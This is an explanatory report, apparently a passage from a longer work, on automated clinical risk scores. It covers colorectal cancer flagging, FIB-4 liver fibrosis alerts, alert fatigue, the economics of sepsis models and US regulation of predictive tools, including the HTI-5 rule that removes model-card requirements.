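NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments and technology, assessed the tool in *ColonFlag for identifying people at risk of colorectal cancer* (2018). Each installation cost £50,000 initially and £40,000 a year for support, plus £1 to £5 for each person tested. The first year would cost £390,000, or £1.30 per person, for a population of 300,000 at the lowest rate, and £8 per person for a population of 30,000 at the highest rate.

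If a British installation found cancers at Maccabi's rate, testing 300,000 people would find about 72. The software would cost roughly £5,400 per cancer in the first year, and the 13 colonoscopies needed to find each one would add about £5,000, at NICE's price of £372 each. These figures leave out doctors' time, and the cost per additional cancer would be higher because some of the 72 would have been found without the software.

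NICE found four studies of ColonFlag, all retrospective, covering almost 3.5 million patient records. None showed whether patients did better, what the extra referrals would cost or whether the tool was worth its price. NICE expected more work for general practitioners and more colonoscopies, though cheaper treatment might offset these if doctors caught cancers earlier. No UK organisation was using ColonFlag at the time. Geisinger's study has since provided evidence on referrals, but its mortality result is too doubtful to show whether patients do better.

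### Models that use more routine tests

Other routine data might identify patients whose blood counts look normal. Ahuja, Meng and Shaukat present ColAI in *Identifying Patients at High Risk for Colorectal Carcinoma* (2026). This logistic regression also uses a basic metabolic panel (blood salts, sugar and kidney function), diagnosis codes and medications. They trained it on 87,825 screening colonoscopies at NYU Langone Health in New York and tested it on another 21,957. The AUROC was 0.93 for cancer and 0.98 for cancer or an advanced polyp.

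Those figures are far above ColonFlag's, and oddly, the model did better when the target included polyps, which ColonFlag hardly detects. The extra blood tests are unlikely to explain this. Diagnosis codes and prescriptions could show that a doctor already suspected a bowel problem, which would be the same label leakage that inflated the first Epic Sepsis Model's accuracy. Everyone in the study also went for a colonoscopy, but an outreach programme needs to rank people who have not arranged one, and their records may contain fewer such clues.

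Results from Britain are more modest. *Genetics, primary care records and lifestyle factors for short-term dynamic risk prediction* (2025) used many common blood tests from volunteers in the UK Biobank research project. The tests contributed about a third of the models' ability to distinguish people with cancer from those without it. But among people with symptoms, a model combining blood tests, symptoms and medical history reached only 0.67 on a measure similar to the AUROC.

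Using fewer tests may reduce accuracy only slightly. *Full BLOOD count TRends for colorectal cAnCer deteCtion (BLOODTRACC)* (2026) tested models that need only age and five-year trends in haemoglobin, red-cell size and platelets. In 6.5 million people, their AUROC was 0.73 for men and 0.74 for women, about the same as the lowest reported for ColonFlag. Researchers tested all three approaches on existing records, so nobody yet knows whether any of them would bring more people with cancer to a colonoscopy than Geisinger's phone calls do.

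## Automatic liver fibrosis scores in outpatient clinics

Liver scarring, or fibrosis, can also develop for years without symptoms while leaving traces in routine blood tests. Much of it comes from metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease (MASLD), a build-up of fat in the liver linked to obesity and diabetes. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) estimates that about three in ten American adults have MASLD, and that up to 65% of those with type 2 diabetes may have it. Most people with MASLD never develop serious scarring. The few who do are hard to identify, and advanced scarring can lead to liver failure and cancer.

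### A formula with four inputs

The usual score is the Fibrosis-4 index (FIB-4), which researchers developed in 2006 for people with both HIV and hepatitis C, according to Alenezi (2026), in *From Evidence to Implementation*. It is a fixed formula:

FIB-4 = (age × AST) / (platelets × √ALT)

AST and ALT are enzymes that leak into the blood when liver cells are damaged, and laboratories measure them in units per litre. AST tends to rise relative to ALT as scarring advances, so the score has AST in the numerator and ALT in the denominator. Platelets, which help blood to clot, are counted in billions per litre. Their number falls in advanced disease, partly because blood backs up into the spleen, which traps them. The score includes age because scarring takes years to build up.

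A 60-year-old man with type 2 diabetes, an AST of 40, an ALT of 36 and a platelet count of 200 has a score of (60 × 40) / (200 × √36), or 2.0. The usual cutoff is 1.3, so the software flags him. A 38-year-old with the same blood results scores 1.27 and isn't flagged, but would reach 1.30 a year later with unchanged results. Guidelines recommend raising the cutoff to 2.0 after the age of 65 to limit false alarms. They also caution that the score is inaccurate in people under 35.

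A doctor could easily find nothing worrying in the 60-year-old's results. ACP Gastroenterology's *FIB-4 may identify patients at risk for MASLD despite normal aminotransferase levels* (2024) reports that, among 52,006 primary care patients with a FIB-4 score, more than two-thirds of those with a raised score had normal liver enzyme levels.

Software can calculate the score only if all three blood tests are on file, and often at least one is missing. When 21 French laboratories automated the calculation, only 29,707 of 134,158 patients had the necessary results (Halfon, Ansaldi and colleagues, 2021, *Prospective screening of liver fibrosis in a primary care cohort*). At Vanderbilt University's clinics in Tennessee, 52% of patients already diagnosed with fatty liver lacked recent tests (Spann, Bishop and colleagues, 2023, *Clinical decision support automates care gap detection among primary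 care patients*).

### Why a low score is more reliable than a high one

The standard follow-up test is elastography, a scan that sends a vibration through the liver to measure its stiffness in kilopascals (kPa). Scarred livers are stiffer, and many clinics refer patients to a specialist at 8 kPa or above. *Diabetes and obesity reduce FIB-4 accuracy in MASLD referral pathways* (Shaheen, Baguley and colleagues, 2026) compared FIB-4 scores with scans of 8,126 patients in Calgary.

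| FIB-4 | Patients | Stiffness of 8 kPa or more |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.30 | 5,670 | 312 (5.5%) |
| 1.30 to 2.66 | 2,042 | 285 (14%) |
| 2.67 or more | 414 | 157 (38%) |

About 94% of patients with a low score did not have a stiff liver. Only 18% of those who scored 1.30 or more had one, so doctors would have to scan five or six flagged patients, on average, to find one case.

But a low score is reassuring mostly because the condition is rare. Only 9% of these patients had a stiff liver, so a doctor who told every patient, without testing, that their liver wasn't stiff would have been right 91% of the time. Of the 754 patients with stiff livers, 312 (41%) had low scores.

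A low score is least reassuring for the people screening programmes usually target. Among low scorers, 9.3% of those with diabetes had a stiff liver, compared with 3.9% of those without. Shaheen and colleagues recommend sending people with diabetes or obesity for a scan even when their score is below 1.3, which would remove much of the saving the score is meant to provide.

### A pop-up at every login

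*Clinical care pathway to detect advanced liver disease* (Zhang, Yip and colleagues, 2023) reports the best evidence on automatic scoring, a randomised trial of 1,061 patients with type 2 diabetes at five clinics in Hong Kong and Malaysia. For 533 of them, the software calculated FIB-4 and a similar score from their next routine blood tests. If either score was high, a pop-up appeared every time a clinician opened the patient's file over the next year. It suggested referral to a liver clinic or a further test such as elastography. For the other 528 patients, clinicians saw the blood results without a score or pop-up.

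| | Pop-up | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 533 | 528 |
| Raised score | 165 | 131 |
| Referred or tested further within a year | 55 (33.3%) | 4 (3.1%) |
| Scans | 56 | 5 |
| Liver biopsies | 18 | 0 |
| Confirmed advanced disease | 11 | 1 |

The percentages in the third row are shares of the patients with raised scores. The difference of 30 percentage points (95% confidence interval 22 to 38) is far larger than the effect of any kidney alert on treatment. The trial ran during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the difference might be smaller in normal times. The researchers had expected as many as 20% of the usual-care patients with raised scores to receive follow-up.

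For each confirmed case, there were 15 flags, about five scans and between one and two biopsies (liver samples taken with a needle). A third of the patients who went to the liver clinic had no liver disease. Only one case was found under usual care, but clinicians there arranged only five scans and had little chance of finding more, so advanced disease was not necessarily rarer in that group.

Two-thirds of the flagged patients, 110 people, got no follow-up despite a year of pop-up alerts. Clinicians may have learned to click the alerts away, but the researchers did not ask them, to avoid influencing their decisions. Diabetes clinics followed up 47% of flagged patients and general clinics 29%. Doctors do not seem to have been picking out the most worrying cases, because neither older age nor a low platelet count made follow-up more likely. If advanced disease was as common among the 110 as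 among the patients who were followed up, about 22 of them had it.

Even complete follow-up might have left many cases undetected. Zhang and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that 17% of people with type 2 diabetes have advanced scarring. At that rate, about 90 of the 533 patients here would have it. Either these patients were healthier than those in earlier studies, or many had scarring despite a normal score.

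### Alerts that American doctors ignored

An alert tested at Wake Forest University's clinics in North Carolina had much weaker results. Xiao, Miller and colleagues ran it in three primary care clinics for three months and described the test in *A Clinical Decision Support Tool Increases Rates of Confirmatory Testing in MASLD*, accepted in November 2025. The alert fired when a patient had a FIB-4 above 1.3 and either diabetes or at least two other metabolic risk factors, and it prompted the doctor to order elastography or a referral.

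At Wake Forest, the alert fired in 1,410 encounters, and clinicians ignored it in 75.4% of them. Orders for confirmatory tests rose from 0% to 2.1% of encounters, or about 30 orders. Referrals rose from 4% to 20%, but this could be chance (p = 0.12). Chance could not explain a rise that large across all 1,410 encounters, so the referral percentages must describe a much smaller group. The 2.1% is a share of encounters, so it is not directly comparable with Hong Kong's 33%, which is a share of patients over a year. A patient whose doctor ignores three alerts and acts on the fourth counts as one success out of one in Hong Kong and one out of four at Wake Forest. This difference is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

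Doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, responded more often to a single message. Fox, Chu and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective study of a case-finding algorithm to detect NAFLD with advanced fibrosis*, told doctors about the project in advance, then sent them one message for each of 264 high-risk patients with diabetes, with a referral order attached and ready to sign. Doctors referred 149 of the patients (56%). Of the 69 who eventually had their scarring measured, 25 had advanced disease, or about one for every 11 patients flagged. The study had no comparison group, and the team contacted doctors only about patients in the highest risk band, which gave the doctors a better reason to act.

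### Trials of less intrusive versions

An alert that does not interrupt clinicians may go unseen. *Failing to Succeed* (Austad, Fantasia and colleagues, 2025) describes a passive alert at a weight management clinic in Boston. Clinicians ignored 86% of the alerts and ordered three scans in six months. Many never opened the tab where the alert appeared, and others opened it only after the patient had left. Several also distrusted the FIB-4 score.

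Three American trials are now testing other ways to deliver the score.

| | South Carolina | Vanderbilt | Houston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | Passive alert in the chart | Alerts during visits and messages between them | List sent to the care team before visits |
| Target group | Recorded MASLD | MASLD, raised liver enzymes or metabolic risk factors | Diabetes, body mass index above 33 and FIB-4 above 1 |
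| Randomisation | 27 practices start in five steps, six months apart | 7,200 individual patients | 16 care teams, about 16,000 patients |
| Main outcome | Uptake and performance of the alert | Referral to a liver specialist | New diagnosis with scarring risk assessed |

The South Carolina trial began in March 2026, according to Clinical Trials Finder's *Advanced Fibrosis Detection for MASLD in Primary Care*. Its alert prompts the clinician to bring up the score, then recommends a scan if the score is high. The alert depends on a diagnosis code for MASLD, but many patients with the disease have no such code. Godwin, Grigoryan and colleagues, who designed the Houston trial, had earlier reviewed the records of 251 veterans with the disease and found that only 21.5% mentioned it as a possible diagnosis (*A cluster randomized trial of a Multicomponent Clinical Care Pathway (MCCP)*, 2025).

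Houston's lists avoid that problem by using test results, body weight and prescriptions. They go to a doctor or nurse on the team, much as Geisinger's lists go to its nurses. These teams also get two to three weeks of training, so the trial will not show whether the lists or the training made a difference. Godwin and colleagues hope that 17% of patients will get a diagnosis and a risk assessment, compared with 7% under usual care.

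The Vanderbilt trial is due to finish in February 2030, according to the trial-listing site Syfrah (2026). Because it randomises patients rather than doctors, doctors may apply what they learn from the alerts to patients in the usual-care group. Vanderbilt has also built software that extracts stiffness values from written scan reports. Vanderbilt Health (2026) reports that the software found every value in 415 scans, so alerts could use earlier scans that are on file only as text.

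### Too many patients for the liver clinic

The American Diabetes Association now recommends a FIB-4 score for every adult with diabetes or prediabetes. That is about 136 million Americans, nearly half of all adults (Roth and Lazris, 2026, *Overscreening Leads to Overdiagnosis of MASLD*). In a national survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, 18% of participants had a raised score. At that rate, software that scored all 136 million would flag about 25 million people, most of them with livers of normal stiffness. Zhang and colleagues warn that the numbers could exceed the capacity of liver services in most countries.

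The usual solution is to do a second test before any referral. In Calgary, referring everyone with a score of 1.30 or more would have sent 2,456 of the 8,126 patients to a specialist. Scanning those patients first and referring only the ones with stiff livers would have cut referrals by 82%, to 442, but required 2,456 scans. It would also have missed the 312 patients who had stiff livers but low scores, because they would not have been scanned. HMP Global Learning Network describes the same trade-off among 1,378 patients at American clinics, where scoring before scanning kept referrals to 5% but missed a substantial share of significant scarring.

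The Enhanced Liver Fibrosis (ELF) blood test can replace the scan. It measures substances the body releases as it forms scar tissue. *Care Pathways for Metabolic Dysfunction‐Associated Steatotic Liver Disease (MASLD)* (van Eekhout, Broekman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed nine programmes, including a British one that used FIB-4 followed by ELF. The British programme cut unnecessary referrals by 81%, and the odds of finding advanced scarring were about five times as high as under standard care.

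How much ELF helps depends on its cutoff. The British programme referred patients with a result above 9.5. In an American study of people with type 2 diabetes, a cutoff of 7.7 would have sent half of all patients to a specialist, while using a scan as the second test would have sent about one in six. Even a high cutoff can leave many referrals. In a French study, *Using the FIB-4, automatically calculated, followed by the ELF test* (Ouzan, Penaranda and colleagues, 2024), 509 of 869 flagged patients exceeded a cutoff of 9.8. They made up 15% of everyone scored.

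Each extra step also gives patients another chance to drop out. In one British programme in the review, every patient attended scans at their own doctor's surgery, but only 25% attended scans at a hospital. *A call for doubling the diagnostic rate of at-risk metabolic dysfunction-associated steatohepatitis* proposes that laboratories run ELF automatically after a raised FIB-4. This would spare the patient a trip and would not depend on a doctor noticing an alert, though few laboratories offer the test.

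Requiring two high scores before flagging a patient would also reduce the number of flags, but it would delay them. Zhang and colleagues found that 18% of patients with a raised score were below 1.3 about a year later. Alenezi recommends that the software also exclude blood tests taken during an acute illness, which can raise the score temporarily.

Roth and Lazris object to automatic fibrosis scoring altogether. Liver complications cause less than 10% of deaths in people with MASLD, and the main treatments are weight loss and control of diabetes, which these patients need anyway. Semaglutide, one of the two drugs approved in the United States for the more serious form of the disease, is already a common diabetes treatment. The other, resmetirom, costs about $57,670 a year, and there are no long-term data on how patients fare on it. Alenezi replies that the new drugs make early detection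 more useful, because doctors can now treat moderate scarring before it becomes cirrhosis, the most severe stage.

The Hong Kong trial was too small to settle this, and none of the three American trials has liver failure or death as its main outcome. The objection is strong for patients with mild scarring, because their treatment would hardly change. It is weaker for the six patients in the Hong Kong trial's pop-up group who had a liver stiffness of 15 kPa or more, which suggests cirrhosis. Doctors would want to check these patients regularly for liver cancer whatever drugs they were taking.

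## What the alerts cost in time, money and attention

In the Hong Kong liver trial, most flagged patients got no follow-up despite a year of pop-ups. The usual explanation for results like this is alert fatigue. Researchers have studied it mainly by counting how often clinicians accept an alert (take a step it suggests) or override it (close it or continue working without acting on it).

### How acceptance changes with the number of alerts

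In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at community clinics in and around New York between 2010 and 2013. The clinics' software showed them about 1.3 million reminders, such as those for vaccines or overdue tests, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

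Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them, with acceptance 30% lower for each additional reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each rise of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

A 30% drop in acceptance can cancel the benefit of an extra reminder. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With four reminders and a 14% acceptance rate, the clinician acts on 0.56. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians, so they could not show that an extra reminder would cause this drop for any one of them. Low acceptance may also partly cause repeats, because an ignored reminder will probably come back at the patient's next visit.

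In *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians' responses*, Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues (2022) followed a single alert for 41 months while the number of other alerts changed. The alert appeared passively in the chart when a patient's questionnaire answers suggested depression. The data cover 418 doctors and 55,649 visits at the University of California, Los Angeles. Doctors responded to the alert in 50% to 60% of visits until June 2019, when the average number of other alerts per visit doubled from 0.6 to 1.2. The response rate then declined gradually over many months.

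The number of alerts a doctor had seen recently mattered more than the number competing in the same visit. Doctors who had seen more than 720 alerts in the past 90 days had 62% lower odds of responding than those who had seen fewer than 125. Three or more competing alerts in the same visit lowered the odds by 22%. The results were similar when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between doctors, so those differences do not fully explain them. The decline began before the pandemic and a major software upgrade, though both may have added to it.

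*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, from October 2025, reports the same pattern for warnings that a patient's genes may make certain painkillers unsuitable. Each additional alert raised the chance of an override, and doctors were more likely to accept an alert if more than 409 days had passed between prescriptions. Many of these overrides may have been sensible, since a patient who has already taken the drug without trouble needs the warning less.

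### Overload and loss of trust

Doctors may ignore an alert because they have too many messages or because they no longer believe it. If the doctor treating our 70-year-old surgical patient gets 40 messages in a morning, the sepsis alert may go unread for lack of time, even if every message is correct. A doctor who gets only one alert a day has time to read it, but has little reason to trust it if the last ten were for patients without sepsis. Removing any alerts, even accurate ones, relieves overload, but restoring trust requires a higher share of correct alerts.

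The New York and Los Angeles results fit overload, but they do not rule out loss of trust, because neither team checked how many of the alerts were right. Ancker and colleagues used repeated alerts as a rough proxy for uninformative ones. They also followed six new reminders to test whether clinicians get used to an alert. Acceptance fell after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccine reminder, probably because patients seen late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Together with the Los Angeles results, this suggests that doctors tire of alerts in general more than of any particular one.

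Evidence that alerts erode trust comes mostly from interviews with staff. *Barriers and facilitators to optimal sepsis care*, a 2025 review, lists frequent false alarms and low perceived precision among the reasons professionals distrust sepsis warnings. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 15 clinicians and seven people who manage alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Clinicians often cited sepsis pop-ups as an example of an unhelpful alert, and one said, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it." Only four of about 444 clinicians answered the initial invitation, so the interviewees may have held stronger views than their colleagues.

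False alarms can also lead staff to turn a system off. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some, staff deliberately disabled the alarms.

Doctors who dismiss alerts quickly are not always fatigued. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. Many recognised familiar alerts by their title or colour and closed them without reading further, and often did not find this fatiguing. Others found alerts tiring because they read them and had to work out what to do.

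Most of this research concerns drug warnings and reminders. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, found 22 systematic reviews with data on alerts sent to doctors. Judging by their titles, 11 deal with prescribing and drug safety, and six with sepsis, deterioration or predictive models. Only one of the 22 defined alert fatigue in measurable terms, as the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues propose measuring it as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline.

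The 30% figure from New York may not apply to risk scores, because doctors can judge most drug warnings from the order on the screen but have to see the patient to judge a sepsis alert. At Johns Hopkins, staff were only slightly less likely to evaluate a sepsis alert promptly on days with many alerts.

### Seconds to dismiss, minutes to check

Override rates are high almost everywhere. The commonly quoted range of 49% to 96% comes from a 2006 review of drug safety alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) examined about 1,500 different pop-ups at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals in the first half of 2023, excluding drug interaction and allergy warnings. Staff overrode the 11 most troublesome pop-ups about 95% of the time and the rest 75% of the time. These rates include justified overrides. Staff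 may override an alert because it is a duplicate or because they know of an exception, according to *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review.

Dismissing a pop-up takes little time. Khan and Schnipper cite a health system where inpatient pop-ups fired 53,106 times a month and took about 71 hours of staff time, an average of five seconds each.

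Checking a patient takes much longer. At the four health systems that tested the second Epic Sepsis Model, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis beginning within 12 hours. At an assumed five minutes each, that is 1.75 to 2.9 hours of checking per case. *Emergency department nurse-led systematic nursing model for septic shock* describes a protocol with a five-minute limit for a nurse's preliminary assessment after a sepsis alert, but this is not a measured average. The total also assumes that staff check the patient again after every high score. If they checked each flagged patient only once per visit, they would need to see four to eight patients per case, which would take 20 to 40 minutes.

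If a nurse's time costs $60 an hour, 1.75 to 2.9 hours costs $105 to $175, which is little compared with the cost of treating sepsis. The interruptions may matter more than the wages, because each check takes a nurse away from another patient, and 20 or more checks find no sepsis for each case found.

### What a hospital pays for

*Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* (Giglio, Macias-Fassio and colleagues, 2026) reports the costs of BIAlert-Sepsis, a model in use at Son Llàtzer, a 450-bed hospital in Palma, Spain. The table also includes costs from other programmes.

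| Cost | Example |
|---|---|
| Software price and support | ColonFlag: £50,000, then £40,000 a year, plus a fee per test |
| Installation and integration | BIAlert-Sepsis: €200,000 |
| Monitoring, support and retraining | BIAlert-Sepsis: €100,000 a year |
| Local testing | Brigham and Women's: a few weeks to a month in silent mode |
| Nurses to screen patients and call them | Geisinger: 16 hours a week |
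| Extra treatment | SCREEN: new antibiotics for 9 more of every 100 patients with alerts |
| Extra scans and procedures | Hong Kong liver trial: about five scans and one or two biopsies per case |

Sepsis alerts may also prompt blood cultures and lactate tests for patients who turn out not to need them. The flags at Geisinger led to about one extra colonoscopy a week, which added little to the cost.

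Simple rules are much cheaper than predictive models. Khan and Schnipper cite $252 to $518 to create a drug alert, plus 10% to 20% of that each year to maintain it. The low cost may be one reason hospitals have so many alerts. One of the Brigham managers said that people always choose a computer solution because changing how staff work is harder.

### Savings at a Spanish hospital

Giglio and colleagues concluded that BIAlert-Sepsis saved money. They compared 6,168 patients with sepsis treated before April 2019, while the hospital still used a simpler rule-based alert, with 1,871 treated from then until June 2024, excluding the pandemic. The share of patients admitted to intensive care fell from 34.4% to 30.4%, and the average cost per patient fell by 7%, from €26,517 to €24,630. They projected a net saving of €3.55 million over five years.

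But costs had already been falling by €129 per patient each quarter before the new model arrived. If that trend had continued over the roughly seven years between the midpoints of the two periods, costs would have fallen by about €3,700 without the model, roughly twice the actual fall. The trend might have levelled off, and the pandemic interrupted it, but the comparison provides little evidence that the model produced the saving. When the model went live, costs immediately fell by an estimated €1,550, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of €3,125 to a rise of €24.

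Giglio and colleagues put the reduction in costs at 26% after adjustment, compared with 7% before it. In their regression, costs would otherwise rise by 4.7% a year. Inflation cannot explain that rise, because they priced every year's care at 2025 rates. Their own analysis also shows that costs were falling in the years before the model was introduced. The 26% therefore seems to include savings from preventing an increase that might never have happened.

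The researchers valued each day in hospital at the public payer's average rate, which was €2,094 per day in intensive care. They describe their estimate as an upper bound because a bed that empties a day early still has to be staffed, and another patient may fill it. They did not measure deaths or alert fatigue, and their model omits the cost of the time staff spend responding to alerts.

The omission of staff time probably matters less than the doubt about cause. IdISBa, a research institute, reports that the model identifies 93% of patients with sepsis and rules out 84% of those without it. At Son Llàtzer's usual number of admissions, it would flag about 3,800 patients a year. Checking each one once for five minutes would take about 320 hours, which would cost little compared with the projected savings. The evaluation was not independent, because researchers from all three institutions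 that developed the model (the hospital, IdISBa and a Madrid engineering institute) took part in it.

Earlier economic evaluations relied more on modelling. In one, cited by Giglio and colleagues, Ericson and colleagues estimated a saving of 0.16 days in intensive care, or €1,009, per admission. That is about €6,300 per day, three times the rate used in Palma, so the two estimates are hard to compare. In another, Calvert and colleagues estimated savings of $560,000 a year for a 50-bed intensive care unit. Burdick and colleagues reported 39.5% fewer deaths and 32.3% shorter stays after a hospital sepsis model came into use, but did no formal cost analysis. If the software caused reductions that large, it would probably be worth its price at most hospitals.

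### Sending alerts to someone else

Sending alerts to a dedicated team has the best evidence of any remedy, but the hospital has to pay for the team. At Kaiser Permanente, fewer flagged patients died when remote nurses handled the alerts, although the study could not separate the effect of the nurses' screening from that of the rest of the programme.

Cheaper systems send alerts to staff already on the unit. Boussina and colleagues explain that San Diego's sepsis pop-up goes to nurses because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor with 15 to 20 patients may not open the right one in time. At Goshen Health in Indiana, the alerts go to unit secretaries, who are always at a workstation and take each one to a doctor. Biesack (2026) reports in *Beyond the Alert* that adherence to a standard set of sepsis treatment steps improved by 11% in 15 months. That result has no comparison group,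 and the article cites a case study from the software company Inovalon.

*Digital alerting to improve sepsis detection and patient outcomes in NHS Trusts* examined sepsis alerts at four English hospital groups. Mortality fell at all four, but after adjustment the fall was significantly linked to the alerts at only one. Interviews suggested that alerts worked better where an emergency outreach team was available around the clock and staff did not have several competing alert systems.

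### Passive display and retiring alerts

CONCERN's passive icons did well in a randomised trial. The depression alert in Los Angeles was also passive, but doctors responded less as other alerts accumulated. The junior doctors Newton and colleagues interviewed often didn't notice passive alerts. Where an alert appears probably matters. NHS staff in *Views and Uses of Sepsis Digital Alerts in National Health Service Trusts* valued a flag on the patient list, which they consulted anyway, because it drew attention to someone far down the list.

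Hospitals can also retire or repair alerts that nobody acts on. At the Mayo Clinic, 11 of the 1,500 pop-ups accounted for nearly half of all overrides, so fixing a few could remove a large share of the interruptions. An expert panel reviewed eight of them and found that four existed to meet regulatory requirements, which makes them hard to drop. Another, which reminded doctors to verify a patient's medication list, appeared before the pharmacist had finished with the list. Overrides of a pop-up about infection precautions rose sharply in April 2023, around the time Mayo ended universal masking, though nobody had changed the alert.

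It is less clear whether staff pay more attention to the alerts that remain. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that removed irrelevant drug warnings and saw its pharmacists' override rate fall from 93% to 86%. The rate could fall that much without pharmacists becoming more attentive. Suppose they had accepted 7 of every 100 warnings, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode. They would still accept 7, now out of 50, and the override rate would be 86%.

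Retiring alerts is also slow. At Brigham and Women's, managers were reluctant to add pop-ups but seldom removed old ones, and changing one could take months. One manager considered a pop-up very good if clinicians accepted it 20% of the time.

### Silencing and higher thresholds

Silencing alerts directly reduces repeats. In a children's intensive care unit at the University of Michigan, 54% of 895 sepsis alerts over three months were repeats, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*. A long silence is reasonable for some alerts, and the painkiller study suggests letting doctors snooze the genetic warning for a year because a patient's genes do not change. It is riskier for sepsis alerts because a patient's risk can change within hours, though the Tufts simulation probably exaggerates the harm.

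A higher threshold could reduce overload and improve trust, but the Brigham clinicians did not want a sepsis alert that missed more cases. They said alerts for critical conditions should catch nearly every case, even if that meant false alarms, although they also complained that the sepsis pop-ups were usually wrong. The managers were under similar pressure from patient safety staff, who, one manager said, tended to think that "over alerting is better than under alerting".

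## Rules for these models and who tests them

The Brigham managers who oversaw the sepsis pop-ups answered mainly to colleagues in their own hospital. US law sets no limit on false alarms, and no general federal rule requires hospitals to measure a risk score's accuracy before turning it on. Two federal agencies have set rules for the companies that supply the scores. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which scores count as medical devices. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), certifies health record software. In October 2026, ONC decided to drop most of its requirements for predictive models.

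### When a score is a medical device

Software can be a medical device, but in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 Congress exempted decision support software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing. It must work with medical information of the kind found in a patient's record. It must offer recommendations to a health professional, who makes the decision. It must also let the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

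A score based on laboratory results and typed-in vital signs usually meets the first two conditions easily. The FDA read the third narrowly in its September 2022 guidance. According to the National Law Review, the agency considers that software fails this condition if it gives a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction, or if it addresses a time-critical decision, a term the guidance does not define. The FDA also counted a risk score for a specific disease as too specific. On that reading, a sepsis alert is a device both because it scores the risk of one disease and because it calls for a quick response. Even a liver fibrosis score, which is never urgent and can be checked by a doctor with a calculator, could fail the third condition.

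The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026 to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation. The FDA is still stricter about tools used for urgent decisions, because a clinician with minutes to act may be unable to check the basis for a recommendation.

FDA guidance is the agency's interpretation of the law, and companies can disagree with it. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside Epic had validated it, and they used it for years without FDA authorisation.

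The FDA has authorised a few tools of this kind. In April 2024 it authorised Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore through a route for new types of device with low or moderate risk. The score uses 22 measurements, including two blood proteins that rise with infection, and applies to patients whose doctor already suspects an infection. Bhargava and colleagues (2024) developed and tested it on 3,457 hospital encounters. In the 698 encounters from other hospitals that they reserved for testing, its AUROC for sepsis was 0.81. The same year, the FDA cleared eCART, the deterioration score that came first in the Yale comparison, through a route for devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The evidence for both tools was mainly about accuracy, so FDA authorisation does not mean that a company has shown its alerts help patients.

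### What vendors had to disclose

ONC's certification is voluntary, but vendors have a strong reason to seek it because hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. A rule known as HTI-1 revised the certification criteria for "decision support interventions", ONC's term for alerts, scores and similar tools. HHS (2023) announced the rule that December, and ONC (2024) published the text a month later.

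From January 2025, vendors had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supplied. ONC called these facts source attributes, and most people called the whole list a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists the main facts: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performed in tests, and how the vendor would maintain it. Vendors also had to assess and manage each tool's risks. For alerts based on published research or a guideline, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) starts with simpler items, such as a citation of the research and the developer's name.

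The requirement covered tools made by other companies if the vendor supplied them as part of its certified product, according to a clarification in ONC's *decision support interventions*. It did not cover a model that a hospital built and connected itself, like the one at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia.

HTI-1 required disclosure but set no minimum accuracy, so a poor model could comply if its model card was accurate. Vendors had to report results on outside data only if they had any.

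### What HTI-5 removes

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) is the final text of the next rule, HTI-5. It describes the changes as a way to reduce the burden on developers and bring more competitors into the market. Most of the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a report to Congress by GAO, the government's audit office. The requirement for model cards will therefore have lasted just under two years.

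ONC had proposed larger cuts. Its fact sheet on the proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, lists 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria for removal and seven for revision. The final rule removes 14 and revises seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). It still removes the model cards, as proposed.

Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the rule deletes the paragraphs requiring vendors to show source attributes for predictive tools, manage the tools' risks as a condition of certification, and review and update the information over time. ONC kept a narrower criterion for decision support and its basic requirements for privacy, security, usability and quality management.

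### The dispute over model cards

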